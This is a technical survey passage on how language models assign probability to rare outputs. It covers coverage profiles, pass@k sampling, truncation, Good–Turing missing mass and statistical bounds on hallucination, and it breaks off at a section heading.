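# How well language models reproduce the rare outputs of their training distribution

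## What the training distribution is and what counts as its tail

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and a program generates text by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. Developers fit the model to a very large collection of mostly human writing and judge the fit by how closely its probabilities match that writing. Stock phrases and well-known facts are easy to model because the collection holds many examples of each, but almost any sentence longer than a few words is close to unique. A model can give such a sentence too little probability, it can stop producing the sentence after later training, or the settings used to generate text can rule the sentence out. How often this happens is a separate question from whether it keeps language models from departing from received opinion, and the evidence for the two is different.

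### The probability of a whole text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of items or more. At each position the network computes one score per token, called a logit. A function called the softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, so that the results add up to one. The model is autoregressive, meaning that each of these probabilities depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product:

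P(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first token, "pond" 0.001 after "The", and "froze" 0.02 after "The pond". The three-token text has probability 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.02, or one in a million.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) distinguishes three distributions that other accounts often treat as one: the unknown distribution that produces text, the distribution of texts in the collected corpus, and the distribution the model defines. The training distribution is the first of these, and researchers treat the training data as samples from it. This is a rough idealisation, because developers cut long documents into blocks, and blocks from the same article are hardly independent. The corpus distribution cannot replace the training distribution, because it gives zero probability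 to every text that nobody collected. High probability in the training distribution means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it.

### Why the tail is heavy

In large corpora, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), and the number of different words keeps growing as the corpus grows, though more slowly than the text does. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) found both regularities in six very large corpora. According to *Using Single Layer Networks for Discrete, Sequential Data*, words that each occur less than once in 50,000 words make up some 20–30% of typical English newswire. Dunning warned in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (1993) that standard statistical tests fail on text because rare words make up so much of it.

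Longer sequences of tokens are much more likely to be missing from the training data. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for sequences from Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the corpus was collected. The Pile lacked 5% of the two-token sequences in the new text and 98% of the ten-token sequences.

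*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) considers the probability 𝒫(N) that the next draw is something absent from the first N draws. Because speakers can always build new sentences from old parts, 𝒫(N) stays above zero at any achievable sample size. The paper estimates that, for sequences of three or more tokens in a web corpus, 𝒫(N) is still substantial after 10 million draws.

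The tail of a distribution is the large set of outputs that are each improbable but together account for much of the probability. The frequent outputs are the head. Which outputs belong to the tail depends on the unit, and when the unit is a whole sentence, nearly every sentence is in the tail. LeBrun and colleagues trained a small model on web text and used it to define an artificial language with known probabilities. In that language, the bland question "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about 1 in 36 million, and a bland quotation about being excited to help has a probability of about 1 in 6 trillion. Even the most probable text seldom appears. If the top token has probability 0.45 at every step, a text of ten top tokens appears about once in 2,900 draws.

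### Rare outputs and far-from-consensus outputs

A far-from-consensus output departs from most of the training text on the matter, whatever probability the model gives it. This is different from being rare. One of LeBrun and colleagues' examples is a sentence about a pond in Montreal's Parc Lafontaine being full to the brim with Diet Coke. Very likely nobody had written it before, so it lies deep in the tail, but it contradicts no consensus because there is no literature on what fills that pond. "The Earth is flat" contradicts nearly all the training text about the Earth's shape, yet it is a common string because people have typed it a great many times, often to mock it. After a prompt such as "Members of the Flat Earth Society believe that", it is close to the most probable continuation.

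A model can therefore readily produce dissenting views, such as well-known heresies, and still assign too little probability to the rare strings in the tail.

### What cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence measure

Training lowers the cross-entropy, the average of −log P(text) under the model over texts from the target distribution. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of k means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options. The three-token text about the pond has a perplexity of 100 because its token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.01.

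Even a perfect model would have some cross-entropy, because text is not fully predictable. A model's excess over that minimum is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the target distribution, of the log ratio of the target's probability to the model's. Nobody can compute it for natural language, because the target's probabilities are unknown. Developers instead report cross-entropy, which they can estimate using only a sample of held-out text.

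Take a toy language with one common sentence and 100 rare ones, treat each sentence as a single token, and compare two models of it:

| | Target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the common sentence | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.672 |
| Probability of each rare sentence | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00328 |
| Cross-entropy (natural logs) | 0.786 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| Perplexity | 2.19 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
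| KL divergence | 0 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

For Model A the cross-entropy is 0.9 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.0001), or 0.009 + 0.921. The two models score the same on all three measures, but Model A gives every rare sentence a tenth of its target probability, while Model B gives each one about three times its target probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain the difficulty in *The Coverage Principle*. KL divergence is the mean of the log ratio, and a mean carries less information than the whole distribution. They propose measuring the share of the target's probability that falls on outputs whose probability under the model is at least N times too low, which they call the coverage profile. At N = 10 it is 0.1 for Model A and zero for Model B.

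In ordinary text, averaging over tokens hides errors on rare ones even more. Suppose one token in a hundred is of a rare kind, and a model gives each of these a tenth of its correct probability but gets the rest right. Cross-entropy per token rises by 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023, which raises a perplexity of 20 to roughly 20.5, an increase most people would overlook.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) examined eight models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters at several levels of compression. Perplexity could identify the versions that compression had made unusable, but it could not show that the lost ability was defining rare words. Perplexity also has a weakness unrelated to rarity. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that the more accurate of two models can have the worse perplexity if its confidence has grown faster than its accuracy.

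### Possible, correctly weighted, or found in k samples

People who argue about whether a model "can" produce an output may mean that the model gives it a nonzero probability, that this probability matches the training distribution, or that the output appears within the number of samples someone is willing to draw.

Knowing that an output has a probability above zero is rarely useful, because every output does. An exponential is never zero, so a softmax gives some probability to every token and therefore to every string of tokens, even nonsense. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys* that any such model would solve every problem given unlimited samples. But when they drew 10,000 samples per problem from eight models in Pythia, a family of small open models, on a set of competitive programming tasks, the models solved none of the problems.

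Distributional fidelity is how close the model's probabilities are to those of the target distribution. A model can give a rare output a probability above zero that is still wrong. In controlled experiments, LeBrun and colleagues found that trained models assign too little probability to rare sequences.

Whether the output turns up is arithmetic once its probability p is known. A single draw misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one hit is

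1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an output has probability p = 0.0001, 10,000 samples will include it at least once with probability 0.63. Raising that to 95% takes about 30,000 samples, since the number needed is close to 3/p when p is small. If the model underestimates the output's probability by a factor of ten, assigning it 0.00001, then 10,000 samples will include it less than 10% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 300,000. This error barely changes the perplexity, but it can determine whether the output appears in an experiment at all.

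In this formula, p is usually the total probability of a class of texts. For a programming problem, for example, p is the sum of the probabilities of every program that solves it. An answer can therefore have a probability of one in a thousand even when each wording of it has a probability of one in a trillion.

Researchers mostly use the formula through a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, a model for writing programs, and ran every sampled program against tests. Three of their sample problems had single-draw success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the hardest, at least one of 100 samples would be correct about 39% of the time. Putting an estimated success rate straight into the formula underestimates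 pass@k on average, so they drew n samples per problem (200, for k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of k-sample subsets with no correct answer.

When p varies across problems, pass@100 can be much lower than the mean p suggests. If half the problems have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.0001, the mean is about 0.05. A single problem with p = 0.05 would almost certainly be solved within 100 samples, but pass@100 for this set is about one half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this effect of averaging to explain a well-known pattern. The failure rate on each problem shrinks exponentially with k, but the average failure rate over a benchmark can follow a slower power law in k, because a few problems with tiny p account for most of the remaining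 failures.

In practice, best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With a perfect checker, its success rate is pass@N. Without one, the rate can be far lower, especially when correct answers are rare. Brown and colleagues sampled a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the best gain from choosing an answer by majority vote or by a learned score was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote discards a correct answer that appears only once in 10,000 samples.

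### Temperature and truncation

Users can reshape the probabilities before sampling a token. Temperature divides every logit by a number T, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A token 1,000 times less likely than the top one becomes a million times less likely at T = 0.5, and about 32 times less likely at T = 2. Its probability stays above zero at any positive T. Higher temperatures work better when more samples are drawn. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

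Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p. This threshold is unrelated to the p of an output. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues wanted to remove what they called the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together get too much probability. If 3% of the probability at each step is on implausible tokens, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain one, and the model has to continue the text from that mistake.

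Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, treat a model as a mixture of the true distribution and a small, nearly uniform component. This component arises because training imposes an unbounded penalty for giving zero probability to a word that occurs. Truncation is a crude attempt to remove it. When a document opens with "Donald", the older model GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other continuation. Excluding a single token of a text makes the whole text impossible to generate, so under truncation it does matter whether an output's probability is above zero. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that common settings exclude between 8% and 18% of the tokens that human writers chose.

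### Where the tail can be lost

Rare text can be lost before training begins, when the data is filtered. For Codex, Chen and colleagues collected 179 GB of Python files and kept 159 GB, after dropping files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or held few letters and digits. These rules are sensible, but they all remove atypical files. Comparing a model with its own training data cannot reveal this loss, so detecting it requires text from outside that data.

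Base training, the next-token stage on the full corpus, can leave rare texts with too little probability. Post-training then uses example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards to shape behaviour, and it can shrink probabilities that the base model had about right. Sampling settings come last and are the only stage that a user with access to the model can undo. Testing a finished chat assistant at its default settings measures the combined effect of all four stages, so an answer that never appears in such a test could have been lost at any of them.

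## What statistical theory says about rare and unseen outputs

Base training is the easiest to analyse of the four stages at which rare text can disappear, because developers optimise a single explicit formula. They use maximum likelihood, which means searching for the network parameters that give the training texts the highest joint probability. Taking logarithms turns this product of probabilities into a sum, so maximising likelihood is the same as minimising cross-entropy on the training texts.

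A text with probability q under the model adds −ln q to the total log loss. That is 2.3 for q = 0.1, 6.9 for q = 0.001 and 13.8 for q = 0.000001, and each further tenfold drop in q adds another 2.3, without limit. Putting a little probability on strings nobody writes raises the loss much less. A model that gives such strings 1% of its probability has 1% less for everything else, which adds about 0.01 per text. A model therefore gets a far lower loss by spreading a little probability over many texts that never occur than by ruling out one that does.

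However, underestimating a text's probability increases the loss only when that text occurs. If a text has a true probability of one in a billion, underestimating it tenfold adds an average of 2.3 billionths of a nat to the loss. Maximum likelihood therefore penalizes underestimating the tail's total probability much more than underestimating any single text in it, which is consistent with LeBrun and colleagues' finding that trained models give rare sequences too little probability.

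### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Base training lowers the forward KL divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) over the target distribution p, where q is the model's distribution. The reverse KL averages ln(q/p) over the model's own outputs. Both are zero when the two distributions are equal, but they can rank imperfect models differently.

Suppose that texts about a minor bridge date its opening to 1912 or 1914 equally often, and almost never to 1913. Suppose also that the model is too simple to represent a distribution with two peaks, so it must either spread its probability over all three years or concentrate it on one.

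| | Target | Spread-out model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.98 |
| 1913 | 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.019 |
| 1914 | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.001 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.36 | 2.73 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out model, because half the texts give 1914 and the narrow model assigns that date almost no probability. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow model, because it nearly always produces a date that many texts give, while the spread-out model produces 1913 a third of the time. When a model cannot match the target, minimising forward KL tends to keep every group of outputs but add errors between them, while minimising reverse KL tends to drop whole groups.

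Base training minimises the forward version because doing so requires only samples of human text, which developers have. To minimise the reverse version, they would need the target's probability for each text the model writes, which nobody knows.

### The coverage profile and best-of-N sampling

Either KL divergence averages away the large underestimates that the coverage profile records. Chen and colleagues write the profile as

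Cov_N = P[ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N ],

where x is a prompt, y is a complete response drawn from the target distribution p, and N is how many times too small the model's probability must be to count.

N is also a number of samples. Suppose a response has probability 0.2 under the target and 0.002 under the model, a ratio of 100. In 100 draws from the model, it appears 0.2 times on average, the same as in one draw from the target. N draws can therefore compensate for an underestimate of up to about a factor of N, but not for a larger one. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the scoring step recognises a correct response, Cov_N determines, up to constant factors, how far best-of-N sampling can fall short of the comparison distribution. Coverage probably also matters for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which can reinforce a correct answer only if the model has sampled it,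 but RLVR's effect on pass@k has to be measured in before-and-after studies.

In practice, the model needs to be compared with correct answers, but the training distribution also contains wrong ones. Suppose 10% of its responses to a prompt are correct and Cov_N/10 is 1%. The poorly covered 1% may all be correct responses, which would make it a tenth of the correct ones, so best-of-N can fail about 10% of the time.

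Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task for which they could compute both KL divergence and coverage. KL divergence improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N.

A small KL divergence does limit how bad coverage can be. For N above e, the base of natural logarithms,

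Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e).

KL divergence is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all outputs. Adding q − p to each term makes every term non-negative and leaves the total unchanged, because p and q both sum to one. An output whose probability under q is at least N times smaller than under p then contributes at least p·(ln N − 1), which equals p·ln(N/e). Together these outputs contribute at least Cov_N × ln(N/e), and since the other terms are non-negative, the KL divergence must be at least this large.

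With a KL divergence of 2 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms) and N = 10,000, ln(N/e) is 8.21, so Cov_N is at most 0.24. For the toy Models A and B from the previous section, the bound at N = 10 is 0.11, and Model A's coverage profile of 0.1 is close to it.

The bound quickly becomes useless for long texts because the KL divergence of a whole text grows with its length. An excess of 0.01 nats per token raises perplexity by only 1%, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats. The bound then stays above 0.24 until N passes 10¹⁸. If the bound were tight, best-of-N would not work for anything longer than a paragraph.

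### Why coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy

KL divergence can be infinite even when coverage is good. Suppose there are only two outcomes, one of which has probability 0.001, and the training set holds 500 independent samples. The chance that the rare outcome never appears is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. If it doesn't appear, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its probability is zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But the model misses only 0.001 of the target's mass, so its coverage profile is 0.001 for every N above about 1.

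With 10,000 samples, the event appears ten times on average. It appears five times or fewer in about 7% of datasets of this size. In the rest, the estimate is more than half the true probability, so Cov_2 is zero. Chen and colleagues use this case to show that the coverage error is at most of order 1/n for n samples, whether or not the event appears. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so a real network's KL divergence would be finite, but a few badly underestimated responses can still make up most of it when sequences are long.

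Their main theorem extends this to general classes of models. In simplified form, with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum-likelihood model satisfies

Cov_N ≲ (1 / ln N) · (fine complexity / n) + (coarse complexity + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Complexity here is the logarithm of a count: how many models it takes to approximate every member of the class. For the fine complexity the approximation must be close. For the coarse complexity it only has to be right to within a fixed power of N, which takes far fewer models. The coarse term accounts for the mass about which the sample holds no information, like the event that never appeared.

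The proof shows that maximum likelihood cannot select a model with bad coverage. Suppose a candidate model underestimates probabilities by a factor of at least 100 on texts that make up 5% of the target distribution's mass. About 500 of 10,000 training texts will be such texts, and on each one the candidate's log-likelihood is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, below the true distribution's. The total deficit is about 2,300 nats. The candidate can recover only a limited amount on the other texts, because it can overestimate some of them only by taking probability from elsewhere. If the true distribution is also among the candidates, it has the higher likelihood, so the model with bad coverage is not selected. The deficit doubles if the underestimates are by a factor of 10,000 instead of 100, which is why coverage improves faster for severe underestimates.

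Text length does not appear explicitly in the formula. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that in the graph-reasoning task the final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but the final coverage profile did not. The conclusion from the KL bound is therefore too pessimistic, at least for tasks where the theorem's assumptions hold.

The strongest of these assumptions is that the class of models contains the true distribution. Nobody has reason to think any network of a given size can match the distribution of human writing exactly. Without this assumption, coverage may depend on the KL gap between the true distribution and the best model in the class. Chen and colleagues prove a better guarantee for convex classes, in which every mixture of two members is also a member, but networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class.

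The theorem also concerns the exact maximum-likelihood solution. For a simple family of models, Chen and colleagues show that coverage can worsen as texts get longer when the model is trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic step-by-step training method, and that normalising the size of each step removes the problem. Finally, coverage of the training distribution helps with a task only if that distribution already contains correct answers at a reasonable rate, so the theory does not apply to answers that people would almost never write.

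### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the probability that a new draw will be an item that does not appear in the sample. In 1953, I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published an estimate of it, which is the number of items that appear exactly once divided by the sample size. For example, if 2,000 facts appear once each in 10,000 mentions, the estimated missing mass is 0.2.

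The estimate works because any mention can be treated as the fresh draw. If we set aside one of the 10,000 mentions, its fact is missing from the other 9,999 exactly when it appears only once in the full sample, which is true of 2,000 mentions. On average, the estimate exceeds the missing mass by no more than 1/n.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives an error bound that holds for every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within 3·√(ln(4/δ)/n) of the missing mass, where n is the number of mentions. For 10,000 mentions and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.063, so an estimate of 0.20 puts the missing mass between about 0.14 and 0.26.

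The missing-mass estimate assumes independent draws. Developers break that assumption when they delete duplicate documents, which can reduce the number of times a fact appears from ten to one. The estimate also depends heavily on the unit being counted. The missing mass may be small for facts, which people can word in many ways, but it is close to one for whole sentences. The estimate gives only the total probability of unseen items, not how many there are or which ones they are.

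### Why a calibrated model makes errors

Kalai and Vempala connect missing mass to hallucination, the production of plausible false statements. They consider an idealised setting in which every training text is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. No rule connects these facts, so knowing some of them doesn't help to infer the others. The model generates text without a prompt.

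They also require the model to be roughly calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in their sense if, among the statements it gives probability z, the average probability under the training distribution is also z.

In their argument, a missing mass of 0.2 means that a fifth of the training distribution's probability lies on true statements the model has never encountered. A calibrated model must therefore put about a fifth of its own probability on unseen statements. Grouping seen and unseen statements together would not reduce this share, because unseen statements are so much more numerous that averaging over the group would move probability towards them. But nearly all unseen statements are false. For example, only one of the enormous number of possible statements about what a person had for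 lunch last Tuesday is true. Since the training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true, nearly all of that fifth falls on false ones.

The result, which holds with probability at least 99% when all unseen statements are on an equal footing, is

error rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where the singleton share is the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose the source of the 10,000 mentions can produce 25,000 true statements in all, and two billion plausible statements are false. For a perfectly calibrated model the bound is 0.2 − 0.004 − 0.07, or about 0.13. With a million mentions and the same singleton share, it would be 0.19.

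This bound cannot be made much stronger, because a nearly calibrated model can have an error rate no higher than the singleton share. Kalai and Vempala describe one that memorises the training statements and divides the Good–Turing share of probability equally among all unseen statements and the rest equally among the seen ones.

This memorising model also shows that calibration is a weak condition. Suppose the missing mass in the example consists of 20,000 true statements, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The model spreads 0.2 over two billion statements, so each one gets 1 in 10 billion. Every unseen true statement therefore gets 100,000 times too little probability, and the coverage profile is at least 0.2 for every N up to 100,000. Unseen statements make up a fifth of both the training distribution and the model's output, but only about one in 100,000 of those the model produces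 is true.

Such a loss is compatible with the coverage theorem, because arbitrary facts make the class of possible distributions enormous. A million people's birthdays can be assigned in 365 to the power of a million ways, and the natural logarithm of that number is 5.9 million. The theorem offers no useful guarantee until the number of samples is well above 5.9 million. When a pattern links seen outputs to unseen ones, a much smaller class can contain the true distribution, and a model can learn rare outputs without an example of each one.

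Miao and Kearns tested the prediction with artificial biographies in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They used small models that predict each item from the few before it, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with that share. Deliberately making the models less well calibrated lowered the rate. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases but raised the KL divergence, meaning the models matched the distribution less well.

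### Innovation and the assumption behind the theorem

Even if miscalibration can reduce errors, Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration lets a model avoid them entirely only if it stops producing anything new. Their innovation rate is the probability a model puts on statements absent from its training data. A hallucinating model must innovate, since all the training statements are true. They prove that the converse almost always holds. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, a model that innovates at all also hallucinates, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen ones.

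By the same argument, with probability at least 1 − δ, false statements account for at least 1 − K/(δ|U|) of the innovation rate. If K is 25,000, |U| is two billion and δ is 0.01, then with probability at least 99%, at least 99.87% of what the model adds to its training data is false. This argument doesn't depend on calibration or the size of the corpus, whereas one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds gives no information when the corpus is large enough.

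Das and Srivastava then restate their bound in terms of the missing mass, p(U). In this form, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about p(U)/(K + 1). In the example, that is 0.2/25,001, or 8 in a million. This is much weaker than Kalai and Vempala's bound of 0.13, but it needs fewer assumptions.

All these bounds assume that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for a stranger's birthday or what they ate for lunch. It is wrong for arithmetic, because most correct sums of large numbers appear in no corpus, yet anyone who has learned addition can produce them. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts and state that there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. They also find no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles, because most publications appear many times in a large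 corpus. Invented references are a common kind of hallucination, so they need another explanation, such as limits on how much a network can store.

Both papers relax the assumption by allowing an unseen statement to be up to r times more likely to be true, given the data, than the average unseen statement. In Das and Srivastava's bound, r multiplies the error term. With the numbers above, the share of new statements that must be false falls from 99.87% to 87.5% at r = 100, and the guarantee disappears at r = 800. Even people who eat the same lunch every day can make r large, because the data then make one statement about their lunch on an unseen day far more likely than the others. The theory therefore gives a very weak guarantee wherever the facts are not arbitrary and a model can learn a rule, a habit or a method of checking.

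Das and Srivastava tested a case that violates the assumption. They trained simple models, which choose each word based on the previous one to six words, on 2,350 short customer reviews. Human and language-model judges counted an output as a hallucination if it could not pass for a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But these models are bad at learning patterns, so much of what they add is gibberish, whereas a modern model can write many new sentences that would pass for reviews. Nearly all the ten-token sequences that Merrill and colleagues checked in new human writing were also absent from their corpus, but few people would call that writing false. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern models, and they note that feedback on which outputs are correct could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

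The theorem's definition of truth also limits what it implies about departures from consensus. A "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training data could produce, and everything else is a hallucination. A correct discovery that the source would never produce therefore counts as a hallucination, and a popular falsehood that the source does produce counts as a fact. The theorem covers unseen statements of any kind, whether or not anyone disputes them.

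### Abstention and guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier theorem to models that are given prompts and can decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It compares generation with the task of telling valid statements from errors in a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can do this task by accepting the statements to which it assigns a probability above a threshold. When possible errors greatly outnumber valid statements and the model is calibrated at that threshold, its error rate as a generator is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. If the facts follow no pattern, the classifier can do little better than chance on those it has not seen.

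Here the singleton share is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples. If it is 20% for birthdays, base models should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Correction terms lower this bound, and they are large for small corpora. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this example is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million.

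Kalai and colleagues then argue that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know", never hallucinates. But it is badly calibrated, in the sense that it gives no probability to answers that the training distribution contains. Minimising cross-entropy discourages such behaviour in a base model, because if the total probability of the model's favoured statements were too high or too low, rescaling it would reduce the loss. Post-training can worsen calibration. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

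Abstaining removes a model's errors but doesn't make it produce the rare outputs it was missing. In the example with 20,000 unseen truths, a model could move the fifth of its probability that it assigns to unseen statements to "I don't know". Its error rate would fall from about 20% to zero, but it would still produce practically none of those truths. Kalai and colleagues connect this with theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and co-workers on a trade-off between validity and breadth. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones (mode collapse).

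Kalai and colleagues attribute models' tendency to guess when they could abstain to the way developers test them. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used such grading. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 90%. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and zero from abstaining.

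*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers and allows refusals. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In the first results from Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing firm behind it, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the firm scores knowledge and guessing separately.

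The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it fails to give the right answer. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and has a rate of 50% is wrong on 10% of all questions, while one that answers 20% correctly and has a rate of 10% is wrong on 8%.

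In autumn 2026 these rates differed widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the older version of the test. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, but this should have little effect on the rates because they are calculated only over questions a model fails to answer correctly.

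Differences in knowledge cannot explain this spread. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by today's standards, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. The rate can also differ greatly between models with nearly the same knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had a rate of 92% on the same version of the test as GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis found the newer model only modestly more accurate. Missing mass may help determine which facts a model lacks, but how often the model makes up an answer in those cases depends largely on how its developers train it to respond.

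## Experiments where the training data are known exactly

The bounds in the previous section concern a model's error relative to the true distribution. For natural language, nobody can measure that error on a single rare sentence. If a model gives a sentence a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the true probability could be the same or a thousand times higher, and no corpus is large enough to check by counting. Researchers therefore either train models on samples from a source whose probabilities they can compute, or index a training corpus thoroughly enough to count how often each fact occurs in it.

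### An artificial language with known probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues used the output distribution of one language model as the target for other models to learn. They trained this "teacher", a GPT-2-medium network, from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text. Because the target was itself a model, they could compute the exact probability of any string under it. They sampled from the teacher at a temperature of 0.85 to bring its entropy closer to that of natural language.

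They then trained new "student" models on a million of the teacher's samples. The students were GPT-2-small, GPT-2-medium and an LSTM, an older recurrent design. For each of 500,000 fresh test sequences from the teacher, they computed

error(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_L(x),

where p_M is the student's probability and p_L the teacher's. An error of −2.3 means that the student's probability is ten times too small. Most test sequences had negative errors, and the errors were larger for rarer sequences. GPT-2-medium did slightly better than GPT-2-small, but mostly within the margin of error.

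Part of this result was inevitable, because the average error over samples from the target is the negative KL divergence, which is below zero for every imperfect model. Suppose a language has many equally likely sentences, and a model gives half of them 1.5 times their true probability and the other half 0.5 times. The probabilities still sum to one, but the average error is (0.41 − 0.69)/2, or −0.14. The null baseline, the value expected if the effect being tested for were absent, is therefore below zero.

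Accumulated per-token errors explain only part of the larger errors on rare sequences. Long sentences are rarer and have more tokens to get wrong, so LeBrun and colleagues estimated the expected error by multiplying the average error per token by sentence length. The observed errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate.

GPT-2-medium's error on the training sequences reached zero at around the fifth pass through the data, for rare and common sequences alike. Its error on test sequences never reached zero, and the gap in error between rare and common sequences stayed about the same. The accuracy on training sequences is probably due largely to memorisation. If a sentence with a true probability of one in a trillion happens to be among a million samples, its frequency in the sample is a million times its true probability, and repeated passes over it raise the model's estimate of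 that probability.

To test whether a million samples were too few, LeBrun and colleagues trained GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and the LSTM on 60 fresh batches of 500,000 sequences, 30 million in all. Underestimation shrank at first, then levelled off for most of the distribution. GPT-2-medium's perplexity fell from 25.4 to 21.6, which multiplies the probability of a 20-token sentence by about 26, but rare sentences still had too little probability at the end. The results were similar when training started from the publicly released GPT-2 models, which had already been trained on other text.

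The plateau is a little surprising because a GPT-2-medium student can represent its teacher's distribution exactly, so with enough data the maximum-likelihood solution would recover it. Either training did not reach that solution, or the improvement had become too slow to see within 60 batches.

### Where the lost probability goes

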